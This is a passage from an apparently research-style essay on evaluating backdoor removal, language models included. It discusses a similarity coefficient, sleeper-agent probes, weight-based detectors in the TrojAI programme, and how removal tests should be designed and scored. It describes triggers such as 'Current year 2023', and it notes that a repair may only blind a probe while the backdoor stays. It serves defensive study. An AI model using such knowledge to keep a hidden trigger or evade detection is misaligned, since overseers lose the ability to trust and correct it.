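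$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}.$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. If the similarity at one layer is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer contributes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Many of the repaired models had a high coefficient although their ASR was close to zero. In most cases, altered triggers also succeeded more often on models with a higher coefficient, so it seems to measure something real. But a high coefficient shows only that the model still reacts to the trigger, not that the reaction still affects the answer. FST had a notably high coefficient, probably because it resets the last layer and leaves the earlier ones largely unchanged. A language model might likewise still react to "Current year 2023" after OSFT without changing its answer. Calculating the coefficient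 also requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean one, so it suits researchers rather than model owners.

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, from which Harabor and colleagues took one of their steering directions, don't require knowing the trigger, but each reading covers only one prompt. If that prompt doesn't contain the trigger, a backdoored model processes it much as a clean one would, and the probe has nothing to detect. Even if a probe detects nothing on a million ordinary prompts, that is no evidence that the backdoor is absent. The probes are more useful for monitoring a deployed model, when someone may supply the trigger.

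If a probe built before a repair does not flag a triggered prompt afterwards, the repair may have removed the behaviour, or it may have changed the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. To tell which, a tester would also have to check the model's output and show that the probe still detects other backdoors in models repaired the same way.

Detectors that examine only the weights do not need a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on their use in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. One detector was trained to distinguish clean from backdoored networks using simple statistics of their weights. Its AUC was 0.99 on small malware classifiers but 0.75 on object detectors. The approach worked best when the defender had clean and backdoored examples for reference,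 and its accuracy fell as models grew. Repairing a model also changes its weights, so a detector trained only on unrepaired models may react to the repair or miss any part of the backdoor that remains.

### What would a sound evaluation contain?

Different people should plant and remove the backdoors, because developers who know the trigger can adjust their settings until the ASR falls, as CROW's developers did when they raised α for one hard-to-remove backdoor. TrojAI separated these roles. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, prepared models and kept the test set on their own computers, and outside teams submitted programs to run on it. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours and learn from their scores, the evaluators also held back another set of models to check whether the programs had become too specialised to the test set.

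The mix should include clean models, to measure how much a repair harms a model that has no backdoor. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly for image classifiers, and found that most do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Clean models also show what a search for backdoors can find when nobody has planted one. TrojAI's researchers found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass.

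Developers should tune their settings on some types of trigger and then test on others. For a language model, they might tune on words and phrases, then test on a style, a topic and a length threshold. The test should still include simple triggers, because a defence that removes difficult triggers may still miss easy ones. When Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences, one left an ASR of 93.8% against BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. They also found that I-BAU and NAD severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset than most papers use. Only about 58% of the papers they reviewed considered an attacker who knows the defence.

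An owner needs to know how often the method fails on a backdoor its developers have not seen. Each planted backdoor counts as one observation, however many prompts the tester runs. If a method removes all of 20 randomly chosen backdoors, its failure rate on backdoors of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The tester would need 59 successes without a failure to bring that upper bound below 5%. The main repair experiment in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* covers nine combinations of model and trigger. Even if all nine count as successes and the researchers had drawn them at random, the bound would be 28%.

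TrojAI combined ASR and utility in a single score, which it called fidelity. For language models it was

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{before}}}.$$

A repair that lowers the ASR from 100% to 10% and the MMLU score from 60 to 54 scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For clean models, the ASR factor is always 1, so a program that changes nothing would score 1 on every clean model. This makes weak methods look better than they are when scores are averaged over the whole test.

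The results were much worse than those in most papers on removal. On the language-model leaderboard at the end of 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and appears to have left an average ASR of about 66%. Another entry lowered the ASR to about 40%, but its MMLU score was 25%, the same as guessing on a four-option test. On image classifiers, one team reached a fidelity of 0.97 by correcting activations while the model runs, after training on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. The leaderboard doesn't show how well SANDE or the methods of 2025 and 2026 would do under the same conditions, so it would be useful to test them on the leaderboard's models.

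TrojAI is the closest of these studies to a full audit, but its fidelity score doesn't show whether a repaired model relearns its backdoor faster than a clean one, and it relies on MMLU, which can't reveal damage to written answers. A fuller test of utility would include long answers, conversations over several turns and working code, as well as harmless requests that resemble the trigger or the harmful requests in the repair data. For a model repaired against "Who are you", the tester should ask that question and read the answer. TrojAI also didn't test the removal of backdoors planted during pretraining. Its evaluators planted all their language-model backdoors by fine-tuning existing models, because training from scratch was too expensive.
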